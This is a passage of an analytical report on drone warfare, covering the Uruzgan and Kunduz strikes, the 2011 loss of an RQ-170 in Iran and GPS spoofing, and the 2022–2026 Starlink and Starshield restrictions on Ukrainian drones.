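In Uruzgan the crew had time but used much of it to collect more reasons for suspicion. Nobody was shooting at them, but they heard a worried team on the radio and saw themselves as its protectors. Many people were watching, yet the screeners' most important objection got no further than Nevada, and the lawyer's got no further than Kandahar. In a similar case in April 2011, a Predator crew killed two American servicemen during a firefight. A distant analyst had interpreted the video differently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple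 missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*.

Distance alone does not explain who was careful. The screeners in Florida doubted the threat, although they were also thousands of miles away. One reason may be that the main screener was a contractor, who said she had to be "100 per cent OK" with any assessment before making it. Benton was in Afghanistan but wanted a strike sooner than the officers around him.

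People closer to the scene sometimes see better, as when the Kiowa crews recognised the bright clothing, though only after they had fired. In September 2009 the pilots of two F-15s over Kunduz saw crowds around two hijacked fuel tankers and suggested a low pass to scatter them. A German officer at a base 10 km away overruled them and ordered the bombing. Estimates of the number of civilians killed range from 60 to more than 140. The pilots were more careful than the officer, but having crews aboard the aircraft did not prevent the deaths.

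Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* offers a more convincing criticism. It rejects the comparison of drone strikes to a frightened soldier firing at a speeding car, because they involve long and complex analysis. If that analysis starts from a wrong assumption, more video may only make people surer of it.

### Studies of strikes and crews

The most direct evidence about results is a 2013 study by Larry Lewis, which Gregory cites. Lewis used military records of violent incidents in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, and found that drone strikes were ten times more likely than strikes by conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties. This seriously weakens the claim that drones are more discriminating in practice. It does not show that distance was the cause, because drone crews may have flown different missions or had different training.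 Drones also released only about 5 per cent of the weapons that coalition aircraft used in those two years, so a few bad strikes could have affected the comparison.

Civilian casualties caused by American and allied forces fell by 28 per cent in the year after McChrystal tightened the rules on air strikes in July 2009, and deaths from air strikes fell by more than a third. Other things changed that year, but commanders' orders clearly had some influence on how readily their forces fired, whether or not an aircraft had a pilot on board.

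Research on drone crews has mostly examined their mental health. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, gave five questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators, 78 per cent of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The 41 operators' average scores for depression and anxiety were significantly below the levels used for diagnosis. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a problem affecting a small minority.

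A larger study by Nelson and colleagues found that 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder within 24 months. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review that cites this figure, concludes that operators have the disorder about as often as some combat troops, and sometimes more often. It also describes operators' recurring memories of strike footage and guilt about civilian deaths.

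These findings count against the idea that operators feel nothing. They are weak evidence about judgement, because operators can be deeply upset or calm after a strike whether or not they read the video correctly. Neither the Israeli questionnaires nor the Army's diagnoses measured whether operators could tell a child from an armed man.

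## The American drone captured by Iran in 2011: lost links and false positions

On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had captured an American drone. ISAF (2011), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, replied that this might be an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft that had been flying over western Afghanistan "late last week" when its operators lost control. Four days later Iranian television showed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a bat-winged stealth aircraft, almost intact apart from a dented wing.

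The United States operated fewer than ten Sentinels, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). This one was flying for the CIA and came down near Kashmar, about 225 km inside Iran. A person familiar with the matter, quoted by the International Business Times, confirmed that it had been spying on Iran. ISAF's statement was therefore misleading about the place, and probably also about the date, since officials later said they lost contact on Tuesday, 29 November.

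American officials considered sending a team to recover the aircraft or destroying it with a missile, but Iranian troops found it first. On 12 December President Obama said that the United States had asked for it back (Vega, Martinez and Radia, 2011, *Obama*), but Iran refused.

Iran claimed to have taken over the drone in flight, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Judging between these accounts requires knowing what a drone normally does when it loses contact with its crew.

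### What a drone does when its link fails

People plan a lost-link procedure before they need it. The details differ between aircraft, but a typical procedure runs as follows:

1. A timer on board measures how long the aircraft has received no signal from its crew. Short interruptions are common, so the aircraft at first holds its course.
2. When the timer reaches a set limit, the autopilot switches to an emergency route. The aircraft may climb first, which takes it clear of mountains and extends its radio horizon. With a ground antenna 10 metres high, a climb from 1,000 to 4,000 metres increases the reach of direct radio from about 145 to 275 km.
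3. The aircraft flies to a preset point and circles there while the crew try to reconnect.
4. If they do not succeed in time, it flies back towards its base, where a local crew can take over by direct radio. Some aircraft can land by themselves.
5. If nobody regains contact, it circles until it runs out of fuel, preferably over empty ground.

*Open Source Analysis of the RQ-170 Stealth Sentinel Loss to Iran* (Carr, 2011) quotes a wireless industry analyst who describes a simpler version, in which the aircraft repeats a loop of waypoints at various altitudes until it regains contact or crashes. The Sentinel's exact procedure is secret, but the International Business Times reports that it included an automatic return to base.

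On a Predator, the pilot enters the emergency route that the aircraft follows if its link fails, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The pilot must update it during the flight, because a route that is safe at takeoff may cross a mountain or a border ten hours later. Military rules restrict what an armed aircraft may do with its weapons while the link is down. The pilot therefore keeps some control of the aircraft after the link fails, but only through a decision made earlier, without knowing what the situation would be.

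The Air Force's report concerns a Predator that disappeared somewhere in the Middle East or Central Asia on 4 September 2017. A new crew had taken over less than a minute before the link failed. They worked through their checklists and asked radar controllers and a nearby fighter to look for the aircraft along its emergency route, but nobody found it. The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* describes four other Predators, all armed, that disappeared after losing their satellite links. Their transponders, which broadcast an aircraft's identity, stopped too, so a likely cause is a sudden loss of electrical power, which would also have prevented the autopilot from following any procedure.

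### Why the procedure needs a position

Most of these steps send the aircraft somewhere, so it needs an accurate position. A drone that loses its link 300 km from base and flies home at 150 km/h takes two hours to get back. With GPS, it arrives within metres of the right place. If GPS is jammed but the drone has an inertial system as good as an airliner's, it ends up about two nautical miles off, close enough for the local crew to pick it up by radio. If it has only a compass and an airspeed sensor, a steady crosswind of 40 km/h pushes it 80 km to one side.

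| | Data link works | Data link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position | Normal operation | The aircraft can follow its emergency route home |
| No satellite navigation | The crew can steer by landmarks on the video | The aircraft relies on its inertial system, and the error grows |
| False position | The crew may see that the video does not match the map | The aircraft follows its procedure in the wrong place |

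Losing both the link and navigation is worse than losing only one, because each can make up for the failure of the other. A false position can be more dangerous than none, because navigation software can switch to another method when the receiver loses its signal, but a receiver that accepts false signals may report no fault.

### The Reaper that flew towards Tajikistan

On 13 September 2009 an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding to its crew and headed for the border with Tajikistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states only that a crewed aircraft took "proactive measures" to bring it down. An Air Force spokesman said in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* that the order to shoot it down came after the crew had tried every way to regain control, and that an F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile.

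Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which draws on military documents released by WikiLeaks, adds that the missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. The operator regained control at the last minute and steered the aircraft into a remote mountainside.

A working lost-link procedure should have kept the Reaper circling or turned it back, and none of these accounts explains why that did not happen. The danger was that an armed aircraft would enter another country and crash there. Nothing suggests that it would have fired its weapons, since that required a command. The Air Force could stop the Reaper because it had a fighter nearby and was free to use it in Afghan airspace. It was not free to do so over Iran, and Government Executive described any American show of force there as tantamount to a declaration of war.

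### Iran's claim

The most detailed Iranian account comes from an anonymous engineer interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists first jammed the Sentinel's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. They then sent false GPS signals, he said, so that its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan when it was over Iran, and it landed by itself. In his version, the specialists did not have to break the encryption on the American crew's commands.

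The engineer also explained why banners hid the underside of the drone on television. He said the landing site and the Afghan base were at almost the same altitude, but the difference of a few metres damaged the drone's belly. The pictures are consistent with this account, but also with a rough landing from any other cause. He worked for one of many teams examining the captured aircraft and may have known about the capture only from others.

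In September 2011, before the Sentinel came down, Moharam Gholizadeh, a general responsible for electronic warfare, told the Fars news agency that Iran could change the course of a GPS-guided missile. The engineer's story was therefore not simply an excuse thought up afterwards, but Gholizadeh's statement does not prove that the technique worked.

Iran's knowledge of where to find the drone is weak evidence that Iran played a part in its loss, although The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) argues that Iran must have done so. Government Executive explains that planners choose a Sentinel's route so that certain surfaces face away from known radars. A Sentinel that left its route and glided lower would have been much easier for Iranian radar to detect, whatever had gone wrong.

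### The American explanations

The drone's failure to fly home fits a malfunction and the Iranian account equally well. In ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011), a senior military official said the military was treating the loss strictly as a malfunction, partly because the drone had not flown home. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*, the analyst Loren Thompson also took the failed return as a sign of a software or mechanical fault. But if the engineer was right, the Sentinel did carry out its return procedure, using a false position.

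Officials then offered several explanations for the malfunction. Government Executive's sources suspected the navigation system. Fox News reported a leading scenario in which the drone had gone into a default automatic landing pattern, though nobody knew what had triggered it. After a ten-week CIA review, a former intelligence official told Fox News that one of the drone's three main data streams had probably sent wrong information to the operator, who may have landed the drone by mistake.

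That last version is hard to reconcile with the first American statement. ISAF had announced that the operators lost control, but an operator can land an aircraft, even by mistake, only if commands still reach it. Both could be true if the link failed in stages. However, the investigators could not reproduce the fault, and they had neither the aircraft nor its onboard records.

Some American denials were firmer than the evidence allowed. On 13 December, only two weeks after the loss, Mike Rogers, chairman of the House intelligence committee, ruled out any outside force. Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, later told Reuters that the service understood the cause, but the Iran Times' *US Air Force says it knows what brought drone down* reports that he refused to discuss the findings. SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone* says he also ruled out Iran as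 the cause, which seems to go beyond what he said. Officials also said they had no evidence of hacking, but Government Executive pointed out that it was unclear how they would know.

### A test in New Mexico

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team invited to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico by the Department of Homeland Security showed that false GPS signals could bring a drone down. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long, of a type that police forces used. It cost $80,000.

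The drone hovered at 50 or 60 feet (the team's two accounts differ) while a transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres away sent counterfeit signals. These made the GPS receiver register a climb, and the autopilot compensated by descending towards the desert. At about 10 feet, a safety pilot took manual control and saved the drone.

Todd Humphreys, who led the team, explained the result to the U.S. House of Representatives a month later. He said civilian GPS signals are like Monopoly money because their structure is detailed and public, but nothing in them proves who issued them. The drone's receiver had a standard check that discards a satellite signal if it is inconsistent with the rest, but this did not help because the false signals were all consistent with one another.

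The team controlled the drone only for short periods. Shepard and colleagues write that crashing a drone this way is not difficult, but steering it precisely is, because the attacker must know its true position to within metres and predict how its autopilot will react. The safety pilot could also still send commands, whereas the Iranian engineer said the Sentinel's crew could not. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls the test the first unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover is possible, and says the loss of the Sentinel had not proved it.

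### Which explanation fits best

Shepard and colleagues consider Iran's claim "highly questionable", mainly because a CIA drone should have used the encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to counterfeit. Some experts suggested the Sentinel might have switched to civilian signals when it could no longer receive the military ones. No public source shows whether its designers allowed this.

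Inertial navigation is a second obstacle. Any base in Afghanistan is at least 225 km from Kashmar. An inertial system that drifts by one nautical mile an hour would take about five days to build up an error that large, so the Sentinel's should have contradicted the false GPS position long before landing. This objection is not decisive. Humphreys told Congress that because GPS corrects the inertial sensors, a false position that builds up slowly can go unnoticed. He estimated that better sensors would reduce the false acceleration a spoofer could introduce undetected to about a fifth, but only if the navigation software checks for such deception.

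Using false positions to land a drone is harder still. Global Hawk's automatic landings were meant to be accurate to about a metre. Iran would have had to control the Sentinel's false positions almost that precisely all the way down, over ground flat enough to serve as a runway.

| Explanation | What supports it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Iran jammed the link and sent false GPS signals | The drone was nearly intact; Iran had claimed the ability earlier | Encrypted signals, inertial navigation and a precise landing |
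| Iran only jammed the link | The crew lost control | The drone should have flown home |
| Wrong data misled the operator into landing | The CIA's review; the drone was nearly intact | The operator's commands would still have had to get through |
| The drone landed automatically by default | The drone was nearly intact, with no crew in control | Nobody has named the trigger |
| Navigation failed and the drone glided down | It did not return to base | So little damage would have been lucky |

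A malfunction seems more likely than the complete takeover the engineer described. The technical obstacles are better evidence for this than the official denials, which came mostly from anonymous people whose agencies would have been embarrassed by an Iranian success. Jamming may still have contributed, since it is much easier than spoofing and could have cut a link that was already failing. It remains unknown whether the link failed completely, which GPS signals the receiver accepted, and what position the drone had computed when it touched the ground. Iran may have the computed position, if the Sentinel's software did not erase it.

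Iran's later use of the Sentinel shows that Iran studied it closely, but Iran could have done so however the aircraft came down. In February 2013 Iran released what it said was video from the drone's memory, and it went on to build copies. Israel reported shooting one down in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-170 Sentinel*, and UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone* reports that American strikes on Iran destroyed another.

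### Watching the crew's video

The insurgents who intercepted Predator video with a $26 program had found a different weakness. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*, American troops captured a militant in Iraq in December 2008 whose laptop contained recorded drone video, and found more on other laptops in July 2009. The interceptions became public that December.

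When an enemy intercepts the video, the crew still sees a correct picture and controls the aircraft, but people on the ground can learn which house the camera is pointed at and leave it. The crew might then fail to find its target without knowing why.

The military had known about the weakness since the 1990s and assumed that nobody would exploit it. An official quoted in AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) said the problem had been "taken care of", but the Lawrence Journal-World reported that encryption was still under way on at least 600 aircraft and thousands of ground stations, which is more plausible given the numbers. According to an Air Force advisory study described by UAS Vision, troops without security clearances might need unencrypted video. Encryption stops an enemy from watching but does not protect the link from jamming, because noise drowns out an encrypted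 signal as easily as an open one.

### Satellite navigation in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 GPS interference was routine around several war zones and also affected people far from the fighting. The airline association IATA counted 220 per cent more losses of GPS signal on airliners in 2024 than in 2021. The worst areas included the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, interference disrupted the navigation of hundreds of ships a day around the Strait of Hormuz.

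Military receivers resist interference better than civilian ones but are not immune. American Excalibur artillery shells use encrypted GPS signals, yet Russian jamming reduced their accuracy so much that Ukrainian forces largely stopped firing them, according to Ukrainian assessments made public in 2024. Jammers at the front also target the command links of small drones, and encrypted GPS does not protect those links.

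American satellites have broadcast a newer military signal, M-code, since 2005. It is harder to counterfeit and to jam, but twenty years later the armed forces were still replacing older receivers. Lockheed Martin, which builds the next generation of satellites, promises that they will concentrate the signal on a chosen region and make it up to 60 times more resistant to jamming there. Because a jammer's signal weakens with the square of the distance, at the full 60 times the same jammer would need to be about 7.7 times closer (the square root of 60) to have the same effect.

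An aircraft can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with a stored map. The inertial system gives a rough position, and the computer searches that part of the map for the pattern of roads, field edges and buildings that best matches the picture. A good match supplies a new position, which removes the inertial system's accumulated error. A more accurate inertial system reduces the area to be searched. If the possible error is 10 km instead of 2 km, the computer has to search 25 times the area and is more likely to find a false match.

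Tomahawk cruise missiles used an early form of this technique in the 1980s. Cheap cameras and processors have since made it practical for much smaller aircraft, and Ukraine has used it on long-range attack drones. It works badly over open sea, snow or featureless desert, and cloud can hide the ground entirely. A town may also no longer match the map, especially after fighting.

Radio jamming cannot interfere with image matching, because the aircraft does not need to receive a radio signal. A drone that has lost its link and GPS could use it to fly home, but an attack drone could also use it to reach its target, with nobody able to see what is at the target or call the drone back.

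## Ukraine's Starlink-guided drones: control of the link by a company and a foreign government

By the autumn of 2022 Ukraine had hardly any warships left, so it attacked Russia's Black Sea Fleet with small unmanned boats full of explosives. One of them washed ashore that September near the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. It was about 5.5 metres long and sat low in the water. It had a camera, contact fuses in the bow and, near the stern, what looked like the flat antenna of a Starlink terminal.

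### Steering a boat from 300 kilometres away

A radio antenna on a small boat sits close to the water, which limits its range. If the boat's antenna is 1 metre above the water and the one on shore is at 100 metres, direct radio reaches about 45 km. Sevastopol is roughly 300 km from Odesa, the main port under Ukrainian control. An aircraft relaying the signal from above Odesa would have had to fly higher than 5,000 metres, within reach of Russian missiles.

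A Starlink terminal carries both the video and the operator's commands. It needs only a clear view of the sky, which a boat at sea always has. The delay is usually less than a tenth of a second, in which a drone boat at its top speed of 80 km/h moves about two metres. Ukraine's official fundraising site offered donors such boats at $250,000 each, with up to 200 kg of explosives and an endurance of 60 hours. An operator could therefore wait outside a harbour, choose a ship on the screen and turn the boat away almost until impact.

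On 29 October 2022 several sea drones attacked Sevastopol together with aerial drones. Russia admitted minor damage to a minesweeper, and video from the sea drones suggests that at least one also reached the frigate *Admiral Makarov*. It is unclear from public accounts which link carried that video. Later models did more damage, and in February 2024 Ukrainian sea drones sank a missile boat and a landing ship.

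The Americans who steered television-guided drones into Japanese targets in 1944 had to follow them in another aircraft. Starlink let Ukrainian operators stay on shore and still see the ship in front of the drone, but the network belonged to SpaceX, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, could decide where it worked.

### The refusal near Crimea

Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, and that Ukrainian drones heading for Sevastopol lost contact and washed ashore. Musk disputed this, and Isaacson soon corrected it. In the corrected version, Starlink had never covered Crimea, but the Ukrainians thought it did. When they discovered the gap, they asked Musk to turn on coverage there, and he refused.

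Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions had kept the service out of Crimea, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to activate it.

The corrected version is more credible, since Isaacson withdrew his own story, although it rests largely on Musk's word. The difference matters for Musk's responsibility, because declining to extend a service is a smaller step than cutting off an attack already under way. It mattered less to the operators, who had chosen a military target and sent the boats towards it, but could then neither complete the attack nor bring the boats home.

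In July 2025, Reuters reported a more direct intervention. Its sources said that Musk had ordered engineers in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing, and that the troops suddenly lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

### Restricting service by place, account and speed

The operator of a satellite network has to know roughly where each terminal is, because the satellites serve the ground in separate patches. It also has to know which account the terminal belongs to, so that it can check what the customer has paid for. It can calculate the terminal's speed from a series of positions. The operator can refuse service based on the terminal's location, account or speed.

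| Restriction | What the network checks | Use in this war | What the rule cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| By place | The terminal's position | No service in Crimea in 2022 | A boat attacking a warship from one rescuing a crew |
| By account | The terminal's identity and its customer | Blocking Russian users in 2026 | A registered terminal from one the enemy has captured, until someone reports it |
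| By speed | The change in position over time | Keeping terminals off attack drones | A drone attacking a town from one defending it |

The operator can also combine these rules, for example by disconnecting every terminal moving faster than 75 km/h in a region unless its account is on a list of exceptions. A remote change of settings can affect thousands of terminals at once, including those on drones already in the air.

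The network presumably measures speed over the ground, so wind matters too. A drone with an airspeed of 130 km/h and a tailwind of 40 km/h would exceed a limit of 160 km/h even if its pilot had changed nothing.

### Russian users, jammers and outages

SpaceX did not sell Starlink terminals to Russia, but Russian troops obtained them through intermediaries in other countries. By early 2026 the troops were fitting the terminals to attack drones. Operators could then use live video to steer the drones far behind the Ukrainian front, beyond the range of direct radio.

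Ukraine asked SpaceX to stop this. The company first restricted the speed at which terminals worked, then limited service in Ukraine to terminals that the Ukrainian authorities had registered. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) quotes Kirill Lyukov, head of the unmanned technology department at a Ukrainian charity that equips the army, as saying that ordinary terminals lost their connection at speeds averaging over 70 km/h after the Russians were blocked. Ukrainian military users had special accounts without this limit.

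These measures, taken with Ukraine's consent, stopped Russian operators from using satellite links to see through their drones and control them. But the measures also made Ukraine's fast drones dependent on an exemption that someone outside Ukraine could withdraw.

Russia tried to jam the Ukrainian link. In July 2026 four drone commanders and pilots in the southern Zaporizhzhia region told Reuters that Russian forces had installed jammers near towns and military sites, and that some of them could disrupt Starlink. South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, indicates that the Russians were trying to protect fuel stores, supply lines and air defences dozens of kilometres behind the front. Ukraine was attacking these with drones, often flown by Starlink, and had caused fuel shortages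 in Crimea.

Starlink is difficult to jam because the terminal's antenna receives mainly from the part of the sky where the satellite is, while the signal from a jammer on the ground arrives from the side. A jammer also has a limited range, so a pilot who knows where it is can plan a route around it. Pilots cannot route around a restriction that SpaceX applies to a whole region.

The network can also fail by accident. In July 2025 a software fault at SpaceX interrupted Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that it was down along the entire front. Starlink outages have also interrupted the US Navy's tests of drone boats, so the American military can lose control of its machines this way too. The operator sees a frozen or missing picture whether the cause is enemy action, a fault or a decision to cut service, and may not know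 which for hours.

### The ten days from 14 October 2026

By December 2024, Ukraine had gained access to Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and armed forces. Starshield uses Starlink's satellites, which number about 11,100 to 11,200 according to Militarnyi's *Satellite Connectivity in the Air* (2026). The Pentagon is its biggest customer. Germany pays for Ukraine's contract, which runs until April 2027, according to sources cited by Militarnyi. Ukrainian drones carried Starlink terminals with Starshield accounts, so the civilian and military services differed largely in the account used.

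Moving Starlink terminals began losing their connection during the night before 14 October, and nobody had warned the Ukrainian armed forces. *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) collects the first reports, in which terminals dropped out at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. One corps reported that its pilot lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time while flying a drone at 110 to 120 km/h. In that time, the drone travels about 300 to 670 metres with nobody steering it.

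Lyukov knew of at least three units that regularly lost contact at 75 km/h. That is close to the limit on ordinary accounts, so the military accounts may have lost their exemption that night. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) says that on the same day Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, reported that the terminals worked only up to 100 mph (161 km/h).

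By 15 October this higher limit applied generally. Slow reconnaissance drones could work again, but the limit still ruled out fast ones. On 17 October Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told reporters that interceptors (drones that ram or blow up other drones) lost contact above 161 km/h. The jet-powered Russian drones they were chasing flew at about 400 km/h. Zelensky also said that Ukraine had driven vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries, and that the terminals worked normally there.

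President Donald Trump said for several days that the service was fully restored. Meduza's *Zelensky says speed restrictions remain on Starlink and its military version, Starshield* (2026) reports that on 23 October Zelensky told an American research institute in a video address that the limits remained. The next day the Ukrainian defence ministry said its monitoring showed stable connections above 400 km/h.

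### Who ordered the limits

The dispute came at a bad time for relations between the two governments. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high fuel prices before the American elections in November, and he wanted the attacks to stop. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys told Ukrainian officials they were frustrated that the attacks continued.

Reuters reported on 15 October that the order had come from inside the White House, citing two American officials and a Western official who had been briefed on the matter. According to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), which carries the report, the officials said Defense Department leaders had received a message that the service for Ukraine needed to be slowed, but did not say who had sent it. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had telephoned the White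 House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and had been told the White House had made the decision.

A senior American official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president". This denial covers only Trump, and the White House did not answer questions about other officials. ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance hinted at coordination between the White House and Musk, while the secretaries of state and defence denied any involvement by the administration.

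Musk gave two explanations. He first said that the American government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide any limits on it. He also accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks. *Starlink Lifts Restrictions on Ukraine, President Zelensky Says* (Hearn, 2026) reports the accusation, and *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) adds that Musk said this "loophole" had been closed.

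The two explanations are compatible only if some of the drones were on civilian accounts. Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, writes that Ukraine uses Starlink for communications and defensive drones, and Starshield for attacks. But Cook reports that Ukrainian pilots used Starshield for both interception and attack. If the military did not keep the two services strictly apart, SpaceX and the government could each say the other's part of the system was responsible.

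The Telegraph reported that Musk had initiated the restrictions, and quoted a senior source who said Musk and Trump "were both in it". Trump denied a report that he had phoned Musk about lifting them. Zelensky called the restrictions "a planned operation" and saw them as retaliation for the attacks on refineries.

Lyukov did not rule out a software glitch, because some terminals began to recover on the first evening. When the limits returned in November, SpaceX told Axios that it had made no change, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026). Zelensky said the company had attributed the problems to a technical issue, and that he did not believe it.

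The October speed limit was much more likely a deliberate decision than a technical malfunction. It settled at exactly 100 miles an hour and affected terminals in Ukraine but not those that the Ukrainians tested elsewhere in Europe. A faulty update could conceivably have caused this by putting the military accounts into the wrong category, but SpaceX could then have said so at once. Instead, Musk explained that the government sets the limits. The best evidence suggests that the White House made the decision, though the sources are anonymous and no official has accepted responsibility. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, opened an inquiry on 23 October.

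### The return of the limits in November

On 12 November Zelensky said that units had again recorded several days of serious disruption and that the 161 km/h limit was back. Zoria (2026), in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, notes that this was nearly three weeks after Ukraine had reported full speed.

This time the restriction depended on where the drone was. Ukrainian forces tested the service daily in several sectors, according to h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield ускладнюють перехоплення російських дронів поблизу фронту* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary. The defence ministry found restrictions over Russian-occupied territory but none over land Ukraine held, while military sources said the restrictions also hampered interceptions near the front. Both accounts could be right, because an interceptor launched near the front soon crosses into occupied territory.

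SpaceX's statement that it had changed nothing could be literally true if the October restoration never covered the occupied areas. The ministry did not say in its October announcement where the fast-moving terminals had been. But a restoration that excluded the occupied areas would not explain why Ukrainian units noticed a new disruption in November.

On 27 November a senior member of the Ukrainian military confirmed that the limits applied only over occupied territory and called them a political decision. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) quotes him and a second military source, who reported extremely high drone losses on some missions and the cancellation of others. In a BBC interview published around the same time, Zelensky said that the Americans had sent "positive signals". He held SpaceX technically responsible but did not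 know who had taken the political decision, according to h.ua's *Зеленський про роботу Starshield і обмеження* (2026). In early December there was still no public sign that anyone had lifted the limits.

### What the limits changed in the war

A medium-range strike commander compared the first restrictions to a nuclear strike and said all operations were on hold. His unit flew Hornet attack drones, some in groups that relied on a single drone to carry a Starlink terminal and relay signals to the others. If that terminal failed, the operators lost the whole group.

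The best available measurement shows a much smaller effect on air defence. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 per cent between 14 and 24 October, so the share that got through rose by about an eighth, from 23 to about 26 per cent. On the night before 26 October, just after the restoration, Ukraine stopped 56 of 70, or 80 per cent, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026).

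Ten days are too few to confidently attribute a change of three percentage points to the speed limit, because the number of attacks, their routes and the weather vary from week to week. The rate also doesn't reflect the difficulty of compensating for weaker interceptors. Ukraine could use F-16 fighters instead, but their air-to-air missiles were scarce and expensive, and shooting drones with the aircraft's cannon put the pilots at risk.

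Even a small change matters when there are many attacks. Cook reports a Ukrainian forecast that Russia would launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August. If Russia launched 6,500, three percentage points would mean about 195 more drones getting through that month. This is only an illustration, because the November limits covered a smaller area than those in October.

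Zelensky blamed the November limits for successful attacks on electrical substations. If interceptors could fly at full speed only over Ukrainian-held land, they had to wait for the Russian drones to arrive. A drone flying at 400 km/h covers the last 50 km before the front in seven and a half minutes. Interceptors that cannot chase it there lose that time and often have to attack it near the towns and power stations they are protecting, where the wreckage may fall.

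The limit exposed attack drones to Russian fire for longer. Cook reports that some of the most-used models could fly at only half their previous speed. On a flight to a target 200 km behind the front, a drone that slows from 320 to 160 km/h spends 75 minutes over enemy territory instead of about 38. Russian gunners have twice as long to find it, and the slower drone is easier to hit. The affected models include the FP-2, which carries up to 200 kg and has a range of up to 700 km.

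Andrii Biletskyi, who commands a Ukrainian army corps, said in October that the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had done more harm to civilians. The soldiers Cook interviewed a month later were more worried, but by then the limits had returned.

### Power over a weapon without knowledge of its target

The Starshield limits gave power over Ukrainian weapons to someone who neither chose targets nor approved attacks. A Ukrainian pilot could know what a target was, have lawful orders to attack it and watch it on live video, and still be unable to fly there at a useful speed. Whoever set the limit did not have to know anything about that target. In Uruzgan, the lawyer who objected to the strike had seen the video but could not reach the man about to order it. An official who restricts a satellite service, by contrast, immediately affects hundreds of missions without seeing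 any of them.

Cutting the link is also a bad way to stop an attack. If the pilot learns of the restriction before launch, the drone stays on the ground. But if the link fails in flight, an armed drone may crash on whatever is below it or continue under its own guidance, and the pilot cannot turn it away if civilians come into view.

Someone other than the operator should still have some power over the link. The blocking of Russian terminals is the clearest example of why this is useful. Russian forces were using the network without authorisation to guide attack drones, and SpaceX could end this more quickly than Ukraine could shoot the drones down. A similar power could stop a militia that had captured terminals, or a commander who was plainly attacking civilians, provided someone outside could establish the facts.

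The refusal near Crimea is a harder case. Musk feared that an attack on the fleet would provoke a much larger war, and a supplier may reasonably decline to take part in an attack it considers that dangerous. But the fear proved exaggerated, since Ukraine attacked the fleet repeatedly over the following years without causing the escalation he feared. Musk also did not answer to voters in Ukraine or the United States for the decision. He conceded that such a judgement belongs to a government when he said he would have followed a presidential order.

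Governments attach conditions to the weapons they supply. Until November 2024 the United States did not allow Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia. Many Ukrainians resented this rule, but they knew about it before they launched anything, so they could plan around it, argue against it and blame the president who had made it. In October 2026 they had no warning and could not find out who had made the decision.

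The limits also did little to protect refineries, if that was their purpose. Lyukov pointed out that Starlink had never been available to Ukrainian forces over Russia, where the refineries are, so Ukraine did not depend on it to attack them. The limits affected strikes in occupied Ukraine and the defence of Ukrainian power stations. They make more sense as pressure on the Ukrainian government than as a way to restrain the attacks that Washington objected to.

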